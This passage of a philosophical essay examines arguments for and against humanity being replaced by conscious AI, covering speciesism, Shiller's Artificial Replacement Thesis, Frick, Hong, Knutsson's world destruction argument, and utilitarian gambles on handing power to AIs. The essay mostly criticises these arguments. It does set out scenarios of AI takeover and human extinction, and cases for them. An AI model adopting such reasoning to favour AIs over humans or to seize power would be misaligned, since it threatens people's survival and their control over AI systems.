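Whether Page's accusation was fair depends on what is wrong with speciesism. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer begins with equality among humans. Because people differ in strength, intelligence and almost everything else, he takes equality to mean that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them, rather than that people are all the same. A being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests, so a mouse has an interest in not being kicked down the road and a stone does not.

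Racists violate this principle by giving less weight to the interests of people of another race. Singer asks why species should be any different. Few of us think pain matters less in newborn babies, who can't speak, or in people with cognitive disabilities so severe that they never will. So if we discount an animal's pain when it is equal to a human's, the reason seems to be the animal's species, not its lack of intelligence or language.

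Equal consideration can lead to different treatment. In Singer's example, a horse might barely notice an open-handed slap that would make a baby scream, so slapping the baby is worse. But Singer thinks a blow hard enough to hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby is just as wrong, if there is no good reason for either.

For AI, this means that someone who prefers humans because they doubt that machines feel anything is not a speciesist. Nor is someone who objects to machines killing everyone, since the deaths of eight billion people would be terrible even if we weighed all beings' interests equally. In Tegmark's account, Musk worried mainly about machines killing everyone, and Page's accusation does not address that worry. The accusation fits better if Musk would have given less weight to a conscious machine's suffering just because it was a machine, but it is unclear from his "pro-human"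 retort whether he would have.

Even if AIs are conscious, giving their interests equal consideration does not by itself require replacing anyone. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 8. If they died out, 2,000 conscious AIs with the same well-being could live there instead. Total well-being would rise from 8,000 to 16,000, so a total utilitarian would have a reason to make the exchange. But if the AIs do not exist yet, they have no interests for the townspeople to neglect, and never building them makes nobody worse off. Equal consideration leads to replacement only if failing to create a happy being is a loss that can outweigh harm to existing beings. Many people reject that premise, and not necessarily because of species, since they may also think that a couple who decide against a third child do that child no wrong.

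The principle becomes more demanding once the AIs exist. Suppose the town's power station can keep either the 1,000 people or the 2,000 AIs alive, and each person has as much to lose as each AI. Equal consideration would then favour the AIs. Anyone who wants to save the people needs a reason to be partial to humans.

### Bernard Williams and the benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams offered such a reason in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He agreed that human beings have no special importance to the universe, because he thought nothing does. But he held that they are important from a human point of view, and he saw nothing wrong with reasoning from that point of view. In his view, "she's a human being" can be a good reason to help someone.

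Williams denied that favouring humans was like racism. He thought racists had seldom given skin colour alone as their reason for mistreating people, and had instead claimed that their victims were stupid or dangerous. People who help someone because she is human need no such pretext. This contrast seems weak, because some racists have been open about preferring their own race, and openness does not make a preference fair.

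In his better argument, Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens, much wiser than we are, who have studied our history carefully. They conclude that humans will never overcome their prejudices, and that things will not improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. If some humans agreed and helped the aliens, Williams thought the rest of us could fairly ask them, "Whose side are you on?" He compared loyalty to the species with loyalty to an ethnic group or a culture, which its members might want to preserve even if outsiders had good arguments for dissolving it.

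If we replace the aliens with AIs, this is close to the question Musk wanted to put to Page. The AI case is easier for the human side because future AIs will exist only if people build them, and a loyal human today could decline to do so. The aliens in Williams's story already exist and arrive uninvited, so a loyal human might have to fight beings who have done nothing wrong except reach an unwelcome conclusion.

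Singer replied in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) that people also ask Williams's question, whose side you are on, in wars and political purges, to silence anyone who wonders whether their own side is right. He thought we should be on the side that does what is right. He considered it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing humanity, but if one really did, he thought we should accept the judgement.

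Singer and Williams disagree about whether anything can be right from no particular point of view, but one can resist the aliens without settling that question. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Even if five lives outweigh one, the visitor has no duty to submit, and few of us would blame his sister for helping him escape. You are not obliged to die just because the world would contain more good without you. A strict utilitarian has to reject this permission to resist, but most people would find it harder to give up than the claim that five lives outweigh one. The permission is also a possible reply to welfare arguments for replacing humanity, such as Derek Shiller's.

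### Moral status and partiality

Two other philosophers have challenged the idea that being human matters in itself. In *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009), Julian Savulescu asked what we would owe to beings far superior to us. He disagreed with Williams, arguing that moral status depends on what a being is like, not on its species. Shelly Kagan, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), was more sympathetic to ordinary opinion. He thought Singer was too quick to call speciesism a mere prejudice, because Singer's own view that all suffering counts equally also rests on an intuition. But Kagan doubted that many people are really speciesists. Superman is not human, yet hardly anyone thinks that killing him would matter less. Kagan concluded that most people care about whether a being is, or at least could have been, a person, meaning roughly a rational and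 self-aware individual.

Some future AI might be a person in this sense. If so, Kagan's example counts against the view that its death would matter less than a human's, but not against loyalty. A woman can agree that Superman's life is worth as much as her brother's and still pull her brother out of the river first. Moral status determines what everyone owes to a being, while partiality is the extra concern people may have for those close to them. Page's word "speciesist" does not distinguish between the two, and a person could reject speciesism about moral status while remaining on the human side in Williams's sense.

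The AI researcher Nina Panickssery takes this position in *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025). She grants that a definition of moral value that requires a biological human body would be hard to justify. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to other people with similar traits. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she does not think she has to prove that her relatives are worth more.

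Part of the force of this example comes from the killing and sterilising, which would be just as wrong if the victims were strangers. A better test of loyalty would leave out the violence. Suppose a couple could either have a child of their own or forgo having one so that a stranger could have a slightly happier child. Most of us would think they were free to have their own. So it seems acceptable to favour one's own family even when the alternative involves no violence. It is less clear that this extends to the species, because most future humans will be strangers to us, however attached people feel to humanity's survival.

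Panickssery accepts very gradual change to humanity, in which each generation approves of the next and no one replaces anyone at a particular moment. Our ape ancestors became human in roughly this way, though no one asked for their approval. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Even if the llamas ran the planet well, the chimps would still have had reason to object.

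Sigal Samuel argues in Vox that value is always value to someone. This supports a similar conclusion, since nobody would be worse off if the successors never existed. But utilitarians can accept the point, say that a happy AI's life is valuable to that AI, and add up everyone's gains and losses. The dispute is therefore about whether we may add them up this way, and especially whether we should count gains to beings who will exist only if we make them.

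### Where loyalty to humans stops

Members of a ruling caste could also say that they are valuable to one another, so neither loyalty nor Samuel's point can justify everything that humans might do to AIs. A father isn't a bigot for paying for his daughter's piano lessons and not those of a neighbour's child, but he would wrong that child if he broke her fingers before a competition. Much racism is wrong in the same way as that injury, because it denies people safety, liberty or other things that everyone is owed.

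That cannot be the whole difference, because a landlord who lets flats only to white tenants does wrong without physically injuring anyone. He has no relationship with a white stranger that he lacks with a black one, even if he says he is helping his own. And if other landlords do the same, black families will have nowhere decent to live. So loyalty seems more defensible when it reflects a real relationship and leaves outsiders with what they need.

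Human beings have something like a relationship with each other. They depend on the work of earlier generations, they know what it is to be a child, and they expect to grow old. But someone who had talked to a conscious AI every day for twenty years might reasonably feel closer to it than to a stranger on another continent. If relationships justify partiality, they will sometimes justify partiality towards an AI.

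The balance of power also matters. In Williams's story, the humans are the weaker side and are defending their existence. At present, though, developers can copy, edit and delete AI systems whenever they like. If some of those systems were conscious, "whose side are you on?" would sound more like a slaveholder's question to an abolitionist than a call to join the resistance. That comparison would no longer fit if AIs became far stronger than humans and wanted them gone.

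Loyalty to humans plausibly permits refusing to build successors, since the refusal harms nobody who exists. It permits people to defend themselves against an AI that tries to kill them, as they could against a human attacker. It probably also permits a rescuer who can save either a human or an AI, but not both, to choose the human. It does not permit deleting a million conscious AIs to save on electricity, or building conscious AIs that would spend their lives suffering in our service.

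The power station is a harder case. A mother may save her own child instead of two strangers, but few people think she may let a thousand strangers die to do it. If loyalty to humanity works the same way, humans could save the 1,000 townspeople over 2,000 AIs, but at some larger number of AIs they would have to save the AIs instead, and nobody knows how to find that number. If the AIs could be stored and restarted later, the people would have far more to lose, and we could justify saving the people without appealing to partiality.

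The problem is worse because AIs can be copied. If such cases were decided by counting the moral patients on each side, a company could strengthen its AIs' claim by running ten million more of them. This is a good reason to be careful about creating conscious AIs, because people who neglect the question now may later have to choose between their own survival and that of a very large number of moral patients.

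### Humanism without a fixed human nature

A right to refuse replacement does not settle what humans should want to become. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), as quoted by Vox, refers to a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human" at a time when new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity. Samuel describes the encyclical's outlook as accepting technology that heals, such as treatments for disease, but rejecting attempts to augment the species.

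Catholic teaching bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image, not on what they can do. For someone who accepts this, a machine that thinks faster or feels greater bliss does not outrank a human, any more than a genius outranks a newborn. The view also protects the people with severe disabilities whom Singer discusses. It does not have to permit cruelty to machines. The Catholic catechism says that making animals suffer needlessly is contrary to human dignity, although it does not give animals the dignity of persons, and the Church could take the same position on conscious AI. This reasoning will not persuade someone who does not share the belief about creation.

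Samuel objects that humans have never been a fixed category. Farming changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping our attention. Healing is also hard to distinguish from augmenting. A smallpox vaccine prevents disease, but it does so by giving a healthy child resistance that most of her ancestors lacked.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, calls the attempt to locate human value in fixed traits "the naive version of humanism". In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have no finished nature and must keep making themselves. AI systems learn from records of what people have said and done, so Vallor compares them to mirrors that show us our past. If we let them decide for us, we may repeat old patterns when we most need to change them.

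On Vallor's view, people could change their bodies a great deal and remain human in the way that matters, as long as they kept choosing what to become. Contented citizens under a kindly AI government could lose that humanity without any physical change if they stopped making that choice. Her humanism is therefore a stronger objection to control succession than a defence of the human body would be. Its implications for experiential succession are less clear, because a conscious AI might also be able to remake itself, and the comparison of AI to a mirror weakens as AI systems learn more from their own trial and error and less from human records. A generation of humans could even use its freedom to choose replacement, but it would also be choosing for every human generation that might have followed.

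## Derek Shiller's argument that humanity should replace itself

The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks humans should eventually let their species die out so that artificial beings with better lives can use the planet's resources. His article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) bases its case for experiential succession only on how good those lives would be and how little humans would have to give up to make room for them. He does not claim that AIs would be our children or that evolution favours them.

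### What Shiller assumes about artificial minds

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally. These beings could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and appreciate a beautiful theorem. They would also be conscious. Shiller admits that this is perhaps the most controversial part of the assumption and does not defend it at length.

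He also assumes that it would be comparatively easy to build minds without human vices. Evolution equipped our ancestors to survive rather than to be happy, so people ache and forget things as they age, want what they cannot have, and treat outsiders cruelly. A designer starting from scratch would have no reason to copy these faults. Avoiding them looks harder now than it did in 2017, because developers train AI systems largely on human writing, which contains our prejudices, but Shiller's argument only requires the assumption to become true eventually.

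### The Future Beneficence Principle

Shiller's main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice when it would greatly improve the lives of later generations, even if doing so changes who those future beings are.

Shiller's Future Nonmaleficence Principle forbids us to improve our own lives when this burdens future generations far more than it benefits us. The principle applies whoever those generations turn out to be, which addresses the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a century or so an entirely different set of people exists. Suppose a government burns cheap fuel, and the people of 2200 live in a hotter and poorer world. They cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most of us still think the government acted wrongly,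 and its policy violates Shiller's principle.

Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this prohibition should accept the Future Beneficence Principle too. The two can't be separated by saying that harming people is worse than failing to help them, because if every policy leads to different people, no policy raises or lowers the well-being of any particular person in 2200. Suppose the people of that year would have a well-being of 40 under one policy, 60 under another and 80 under a third. A rule against lowering well-being can then only forbid choosing a lower figure over a higher one, so it favours 80 over 60 just as it favours 60 over 40. Shiller doubts that 60 could be singled out as the level history is heading towards, which we only have to avoid falling below, because the whole course of history depends on what we choose.

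He adds that most important policies will do both good and harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, we would have to reject policies that did far more good than harm. This shows that future benefits count, but not that they count as much as future harms.

Shiller's use of "future generations" leaves a bigger gap in the argument. In the fuel example, the people of 2200 are human whichever policy we choose. Someone could accept a duty to make future human lives go well without accepting a duty to make room for other beings whose lives would go better. Shiller would call this restriction a bias towards our own species, so he needs an argument against that bias as well as the principle.

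### From better children to a better species

The argument resembles one about choosing children. In 2001 Julian Savulescu proposed that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, a principle he called procreative beneficence. Under this principle, if one of a couple's two embryos carries a gene for a painful disease, they should choose the other. Shiller extends the principle to a choice between a human child and an artificial one. It favours the artificial child if that child would have the better life, and he thinks being made of silicon makes no moral difference.

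In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) agrees that the principle would lead to a world inhabited only by machines, but rejects it because it asks too much of parents, whose own happiness also matters. He prefers the view that responsible parents need only give their child a good life, rather than the best one available. Most human children would presumably meet that standard. But if machines took the best jobs and the most important social roles, human children might no longer be able to expect a satisfying life, and parents would again have a reason to choose a machine. It would be strange to accept that reason without first trying to stop machines from displacing humans.

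Savulescu's principle concerns only the next generation, so Shiller does not rely on it alone. He adds that if artificial beings could maintain a utopia indefinitely, every later generation would benefit, and the reason to replace ourselves would be much stronger.

Finally, Shiller argues that land, energy and raw materials are finite, and he expects artificial beings to get more well-being out of them than humans can. He concludes that once we can design beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. In a footnote, he says the stronger thesis that we should also replace all animal life on Earth is about equally plausible, partly because wild animals suffer so much.

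Shiller suggests that humanity could die out if people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or if each generation were much smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would take about 33 generations, or a thousand years, to disappear. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial descendants. Shiller does not defend forcing extinction on people who do not want it or ask anyone to commit suicide.

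Shiller also leaves open whether we would be wrong to refuse. He says only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do, and he accepts that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. That right would make complete extinction unlikely, because even if 99.9 per cent of people found the argument convincing, a few religious communities that kept having large families could sustain the species.

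### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that a perfect life would be shallow, because much of what we value comes from overcoming difficulties that might have defeated us. He accepts this but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to manage money badly so that later financial security will mean more to them. And if some imperfections do make life better, designers could include them, for example by building beings who die, or who look for love and usually fail to find it because of their own insecurities.

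That reply creates another problem, because a designer who gave someone a gambling problem to add depth to their life would seem to be treating them badly, even if the life turned out well. Artificial people could reasonably blame whoever chose their weaknesses, though we do not blame evolution for ours. The designers could avoid this by leaving the hardships to chance, but they would then have less control over how good the lives were.

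Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects this to be harder than building new beings, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and changing one trait can cause problems with others. Even perfected humans would need food and space. But if people could upload their minds to computers, they might avoid both needs and enjoy most of the benefits that Shiller reserves for their successors. To answer this, he would have to show that uploading would remain much harder than creating equally good minds from scratch.

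Finally, humans might add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that a designer could produce beings who differ from one another far more than humans do. He also doubts that it would be fair to create people with worse lives just for variety. But he suggests that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for diversity's sake. These two points are in some tension, because if it is unfair to create worse-off people for the sake of variety, it is unfair to create even a few. The easiest way to reconcile them is to say that the remaining humans would have children for the ordinary reasons, and that the rest of the world would let them.

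### How much the last humans would cost

Shiller's concession about a token population changes the argument more than he acknowledges. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources, and each unit gives humans 1 unit of well-being a year or artificial beings 5. The pattern does not depend on these invented figures.

| Resources kept for humans | Human well-being | Artificial well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
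| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| 17% | 17 | 415 | 432 |
| 1% | 1 | 495 | 496 |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Going from an all-human world to one without humans adds 400. Keeping 1 per cent of the resources for humans gives up 4 of that, so extinction itself accounts for 1 per cent of the gain. If 100 units could support ten billion people, 1 unit could support 100 million, more than the population of Germany and enough for cities, universities and several languages.

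Making artificial beings more efficient barely changes this. If they got 1,000 units of well-being from each unit of resources, keeping 1 per cent of resources for humans would still reduce the gain by only about 1 per cent. So Shiller's argument gives a strong reason to share the world's resources with artificial beings, but a very weak reason to eliminate the remaining humans. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival is worth more than 4 units of well-being in the example should keep the last 100 million people.

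Such a compromise would not protect everything people care about. A small community surrounded by far more powerful beings would survive only as long as those beings allowed it, and would have little say in what happened elsewhere. So the figures weaken the case for human extinction, but not the case for a very large transfer of power.

### Whether the replacing would ever stop

If humans should make way for beings with better lives, those beings should presumably make way for still better ones. Suppose the first successors yield 500 a year, a second kind would yield 900, and a third would yield 901. The Future Beneficence Principle would recommend replacing the first kind with the second if this required little sacrifice. But the principle applies only when the improvement is great, so it would not clearly recommend replacing the second kind with the third.

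Total utilitarianism has no such limit. If the grief and disruption of switching to the third kind caused a one-time loss of 60 units of well-being, the extra 1 unit a year would make up for it in sixty years and produce a net gain after that. A total utilitarian would therefore switch unless an even better successor was likely to arrive within sixty years. Replacement would stop only when no further improvement was possible or when the next one would take too long to make up for the loss it caused.

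Successors might avoid being replaced in turn by improving themselves. Shiller thinks humans are hard to repair, but engineers could build artificial beings that were easy to upgrade. The next, better beings could then be the same ones after an upgrade, and nobody would have to disappear. This would end the regress of replacements, but humans could avoid replacement in the same way if they became equally easy to upgrade.

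The process need not lead to better individual lives either. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an alternative to utilitarianism, imagines a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are only just worth living. If their well-being added up to 600 a year, a total utilitarian would have to prefer them to Shiller's flourishing successors, whose well-being totals 500. This is a version of Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population with barely good lives is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Shiller is not committed to it, because he defends replacing humans with beings who are individually better off.

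The regress does not make Shiller's argument inconsistent. Every human generation already gives way to another, and we do not usually think this makes its life pointless. But the regress does make it harder to dismiss human reluctance as mere bias. If the first successors loved one another and valued what they had built, they would probably not want to give it all up for strangers with a higher score. We might think their refusal reasonable, in which case ours seems reasonable too. Shiller could reply that they should overcome their attachments too, or that we should build them without any. But a being that did not care about its own community's future would lack something that many people consider part of a good life.

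### Johann Frick on the final value of humanity

Shiller says that readers may treat his argument as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its assumptions by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. He suggests that sceptics could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we can know we have done so. They could also claim that something about humans is irreplaceable, or deny that we owe much to future generations. He thinks that denying we can create artificial minds is reasonable but leaves the moral question unanswered.

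The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is not replaceable. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. On that view humanity is a kind of container for happiness, and a container that held more could replace it. The other is that humanity has final value, so the proper response is to sustain it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws a similar distinction and connects the second view with the importance of conserving valuable things that already exist.

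People often value things in this way. A museum would not let someone paint a slightly better picture over a good one. *Alignment and Succession* describes an engineered forest with trees that are easy to climb, glowing mushrooms that light the paths, and bears that never attack people. The writer would love such a forest to exist but would not want it to replace all the others. Similarly, someone could welcome happy artificial beings and still think humanity should continue alongside them.

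Shiller thinks it is hard to name anything valuable about humans that we could not give to our successors. He considers naturalness, which artificial beings lack by definition, but says that treating it as a supreme value would be ad hoc. This misses part of the objection. The museum's picture matters partly because it is that particular picture, with a history that nobody can give to a replacement, even one with all the same qualities.

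Even if humanity has final value, it is a further question how many humans we should preserve. Shiller doubts that preserving a species requires more than a token number of its members. If he is right, Frick's view would justify preserving the 100 million people in the example but would not entitle humans to the other 99 units of resources. A defender of humanity might say that humanity's value depends on people governing themselves and having room to develop, not just on their survival as a protected population. That would justify a larger share, though it is hard to say how large.

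As *‘Humanity’* notes, Frick also ends by asking what has to survive but gives no positive answer, and most people do not think humanity is simply all the humans who happen to be alive. Humanity seems more like an institution that can outlast its members. If such an institution could admit artificial members, the final value of humanity would not count against every kind of replacement.

It is also unclear whether a longer history is better. In *A good exit*, Handfield compares a species that fills a city the size of New York for a short time with one that fills a town the size of Swindon for much longer. Both histories contain the same number of equally good lives, and Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer one. Someone who agrees could value humanity highly without thinking that each extra century makes it more valuable. But this would not justify ending humanity now, since neither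 species in Handfield's example misses out on any good lives.

### Whether anyone loses if we do not build successors

Shiller could also be wrong about what we owe to beings who do not yet exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that we should be in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, we have no duty to create the successors, however happy they would be.

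*Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) shows how few theories of well-being can use this defence. Frank Hong imagines replacing one happy human with ten AIs, each with 100 times as much well-being, on the same resources. Total and average well-being both rise. They also rise if we give extra weight to the worst off, because ten very happy beings still add more than one human did. If the first replacement is an improvement, so is the next, and after enough steps no humans remain. Anyone who accepts each step, and that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, has to accept that the world without humans is the best in the sequence.

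Only a strong version of Narveson's view conflicts with the first step, one on which an outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in both. The ten AIs do not exist in the human world, so creating them does not make things better for them.

The same view permits too much. Suppose that if we conserve the environment, we will have a well-being of 100 and so will future people. If we exploit it, we will have 110, and a different set of future people will have 50. Exploiting it makes nobody worse off, so a strong version of the view gives no grounds for condemning us. A weaker version, which also gives some importance to how well off people are overall, can give grounds for condemning the exploitation, but it can also support choosing the happy AIs.

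The economist and philosopher John Broome raised another difficulty, the "greediness objection", which Frick's article discusses. Suppose we create a billion happy AIs and thereby make every human's life slightly worse. If creating happy beings is neutral, in the sense that the outcomes with and without them cannot be ranked, we may be unable to say that the combined result is worse. The neutral addition would then cancel a real harm, which would be a serious weakness in a view that people had adopted to protect humans from AI.

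The strong view also rules out only the claim that we ought to replace ourselves. If every human freely chose to have no children, the people who would have been born could not complain either. Successionists who say only that replacement would be acceptable could therefore agree with Narveson.

### Giving humanity a share as a group

Hong tries to keep well-being as the only value while still giving humans a reason not to disappear. He proposes group prioritarianism, the view that benefits to a group count for less the better off the group as a whole already is. He suggests that most people would save the last polar bears from a new shopping centre, even if the centre would add more to total human well-being than the bears would lose.

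In one version, we take the square root of each group's total well-being and add the results. In the resource example, a world with only artificial beings scores √500, or about 22.4. Keeping 1 per cent of the resources for humans gives √1 + √495, or about 23.2, so humanity's survival now makes the world better. The score is highest, at about 24.5, when humans keep roughly 17 per cent. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, the best division gives each group half.

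The answer therefore depends heavily on a mathematical choice that is hard to justify independently, and it also depends on how we count groups. If there were ten distinct kinds of artificial being, each as efficient as before, the square-root version would give humans only about 2 per cent. Hong admits that he has no complete theory of which groups count, and says we have to rely partly on our judgements about which divisions seem fair.

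Hong usefully distinguishes between creating a new group and eliminating an existing one. He is neutral about creating one, so in his view humans have no duty to build happy AIs. Once AIs exist, their interests count, but so do those of humanity as a group, and eliminating humans would make the world worse. This view is closer to many people's intuitions than either total utilitarianism or strict neutrality about future beings.

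### The cost of being the last generation

The Future Beneficence Principle applies only if it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Replacing humanity may require more than that if, as Scheffler argued, much of what we value depends on people living after us. Handfield considers this the most powerful kind of reason to prolong the species, and calls it partial rather than impartial because it depends on each generation's attachment to its own projects.

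In Handfield's simple model, a generation's well-being is the sum of private goods, such as pleasure and health, and shared goods, which come from later generations continuing what it began. Suppose private goods contribute 70 and shared goods 30. If the last humans expect nobody to continue their work, they lose up to 30 of the 100. If artificial successors finish their science, perform their music and maintain their laws, the loss could be much smaller. Handfield thinks that cultural continuity matters more than biology in this respect, but that the same achievements by unrelated aliens would not benefit us. So Shiller's case is stronger the more the artificial successors take an interest in our projects, even though he selects them for their happiness.

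Someone will suffer this loss whatever we do. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and even a species that escaped to other stars would run out of usable energy. Replacing ourselves would only bring the loss forward. The timing may not matter from an impartial point of view, as Lenman argued, but it matters a great deal to us if we are the last generation.

Handfield expects these two points of view to conflict eventually. In the distant future, life may become so wretched that it would be impartially better to have no more children, although people would still want someone to continue their work. Shiller's argument would bring this conflict much closer, because he thinks impartial reasons could favour ending humanity while human lives are still good. He warns that attachments to our own kind can turn into prejudice, but they need not, as with the loyalty to humans that Bernard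 Williams defends.

### Killing everyone in order to replace them

Shiller rules out force, but a utilitarian would need a reason to rule it out too. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes a case called Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill every human, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with new beings such as sentient machines. This would increase total future well-being, perhaps only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right if nothing else would produce a greater total. It implies the same in a related case where the victims already live in a paradise without suffering.

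The resource example shows why a peaceful transition would look wasteful to a strict utilitarian. If the human share of resources fell steadily from 100 per cent to nothing over a century, the world would average 300 units of well-being a year. Killing everyone at the start would raise this to 500, a gain of 20,000 over the century. That figure subtracts the happiness the victims would have had. It leaves out their fear and pain and the risk that the plan would fail, but a quick and reliable enough method would make both small.

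Simon Knutsson set out to defend negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Critics often object that negative utilitarians would have to destroy the world if they could. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians face an equally serious objection, so they cannot use this one to show that their own theory is better. He finds what their theory implies harder to accept, because we sometimes think it right to kill to prevent something terrible, but hardly ever to create more happiness.

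Some utilitarians reply by welcoming replacement. Knutsson quotes the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagined a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot" and hoped that such beings would one day replace us. Tännsjö may have had a gradual and peaceful change in mind, and Knutsson knows of no passage in which Tännsjö defends killing everyone to bring it about.

Others say that killing everyone would almost never be the best action in practice, because an attempt might fail, start a war or produce an AI that filled the galaxy with suffering. Utilitarians can add that people do more good if they develop a firm disposition not to kill than if they calculate each time. These are good reasons for a utilitarian not to plan a massacre, but they make its wrongness depend on how likely it is to turn out badly. Knutsson also points out that a person with the best possible dispositions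 might refuse to perform an act that utilitarianism still counts as right.

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, gave a different answer in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (richard_ngo, 2019), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Shulman does not identify as a utilitarian and rejects replacement mainly on contractarian grounds, which concern how people with different values could agree to live together. He also argued that utilitarians should want to commit in advance not to harm everyone else for the sake of their theory, since they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. He thought that, with billions of galaxies available, it would be absurdly single-minded to refuse to leave even one to the beings who already exist.

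Knutsson asked what would happen if a dictator were so powerful that he had no tactical reason to respect other people's wishes. Shulman answered that even a dictator might have to deal with aliens, or might be living in a simulation designed to test how such people behave. Knutsson found these possibilities too speculative to rely on so heavily, which seems right. Shulman's more convincing point is that everyone else has reason to stop such a person from gaining power. Stopping him would protect people from a fanatical utilitarian, but it does not give the utilitarian a reason to think the killing would be wrong.

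Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, proposed a version of Knutsson's case without the violence. Almost everyone has become a utilitarian, and humans have already settled the universe. Someone then invents happier beings, and people decide to make way for them. This no longer seems like an atrocity, because nobody imposes utilitarianism on anyone else, which suggests that much of the horror in Knutsson's case comes from the killing. Shiller can agree, but only if he gives people's wishes and rights a weight that doesn't depend on total well-being.

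### Utilitarianism at AI companies

In September 2026, AI Frontiers published *Suicidal Compassion*, which claims that total utilitarianism is common among AI developers and could lead them to risk human extinction. The essay compares future AIs to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much well-being from resources that utilitarians would have to give it everything. It quotes a paper in which Shulman and Nick Bostrom say that total well-being would be much greater in the long run if such beings populated the world instead of "life as we know it".

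The philosophical part of this charge is largely correct. *The standard case for delaying AI* makes a similar point from within the Effective Altruism community. An asteroid that destroyed civilisation would end all future value, but an AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. Someone who cares impartially about total well-being therefore cannot assume that human extinction by AI would be as great a loss as extinction by asteroid.

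Bostrom and Shulman also discuss a compromise that gives AIs 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. AI Frontiers compares the human share to a terrarium, which somewhat understates it if the resources include stars, since 0.01 per cent of the Milky Way's stars would be at least ten million. In the resource example, giving humans this share would reduce the total by only 0.04 units, so a utilitarian who cared even slightly about cooperation or had doubts about utilitarianism would have reason to offer it.

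The essay's better point is that nobody may be able to guarantee this compromise. Suppose humans could make themselves safe only by keeping half the resources, which gives a total of 300. The alternative is to hand power to AIs that are equally likely to leave humans 1 per cent or wipe them out, which gives an average of 498. A strict total utilitarian would therefore take the gamble, despite the 50 per cent chance of human extinction.

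Enough doubt about whether AIs would be conscious could reverse this conclusion. If AIs would get five times as much well-being from the same resources as humans, giving those resources to humans does more expected good only if the chance that AIs are conscious is below one in five. If AIs would be a thousand times as efficient, the chance must be below one in a thousand. Utilitarians who are also unsure about utilitarianism have a better reason to refuse, because other moral views consider the gamble terribly wrong.

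AI Frontiers is less convincing about the people involved. It cites an estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this comes from one researcher, Andrew Critch, and not from a survey. Much of the other evidence consists of friendships, marriages and connections to Effective Altruism. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. Someone can find total utilitarianism attractive and still reject that conclusion, as most people do with the extreme conclusions of moral theories.

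The essay suggests that the US government might eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. A rule about conduct, such as one barring employees from releasing a powerful AI without outside approval, would be fairer and probably more effective. It would stop a utilitarian, a hurried employee or a spy, and no one would have to investigate their views on population ethics.

AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, a theory in which each person gives more weight to the well-being of those more closely connected to them. A mother may care more about her daughter than about a stranger, and humans may care more about one another than about newly built machines. The theory also gives more moral weight to an individual who contributes something irreplaceable to a community, so a billion interchangeable AIs would count for much less than their numbers suggest. It would give AIs little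 autonomy until they had become part of human society.

This would prevent the kind of sudden replacement that utilitarianism can recommend, but it offers less protection against a gradual one. After a century of friendships, shared work and perhaps adopted artificial children, many AIs might be better connected than most people, and some would contribute things that nobody else could. A lonely man with no special talents would then be worse off under Eigenism than under utilitarianism, which counts his happiness as much as anyone else's.

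## Richard Sutton and effective accelerationism on replacement as the next step in evolution

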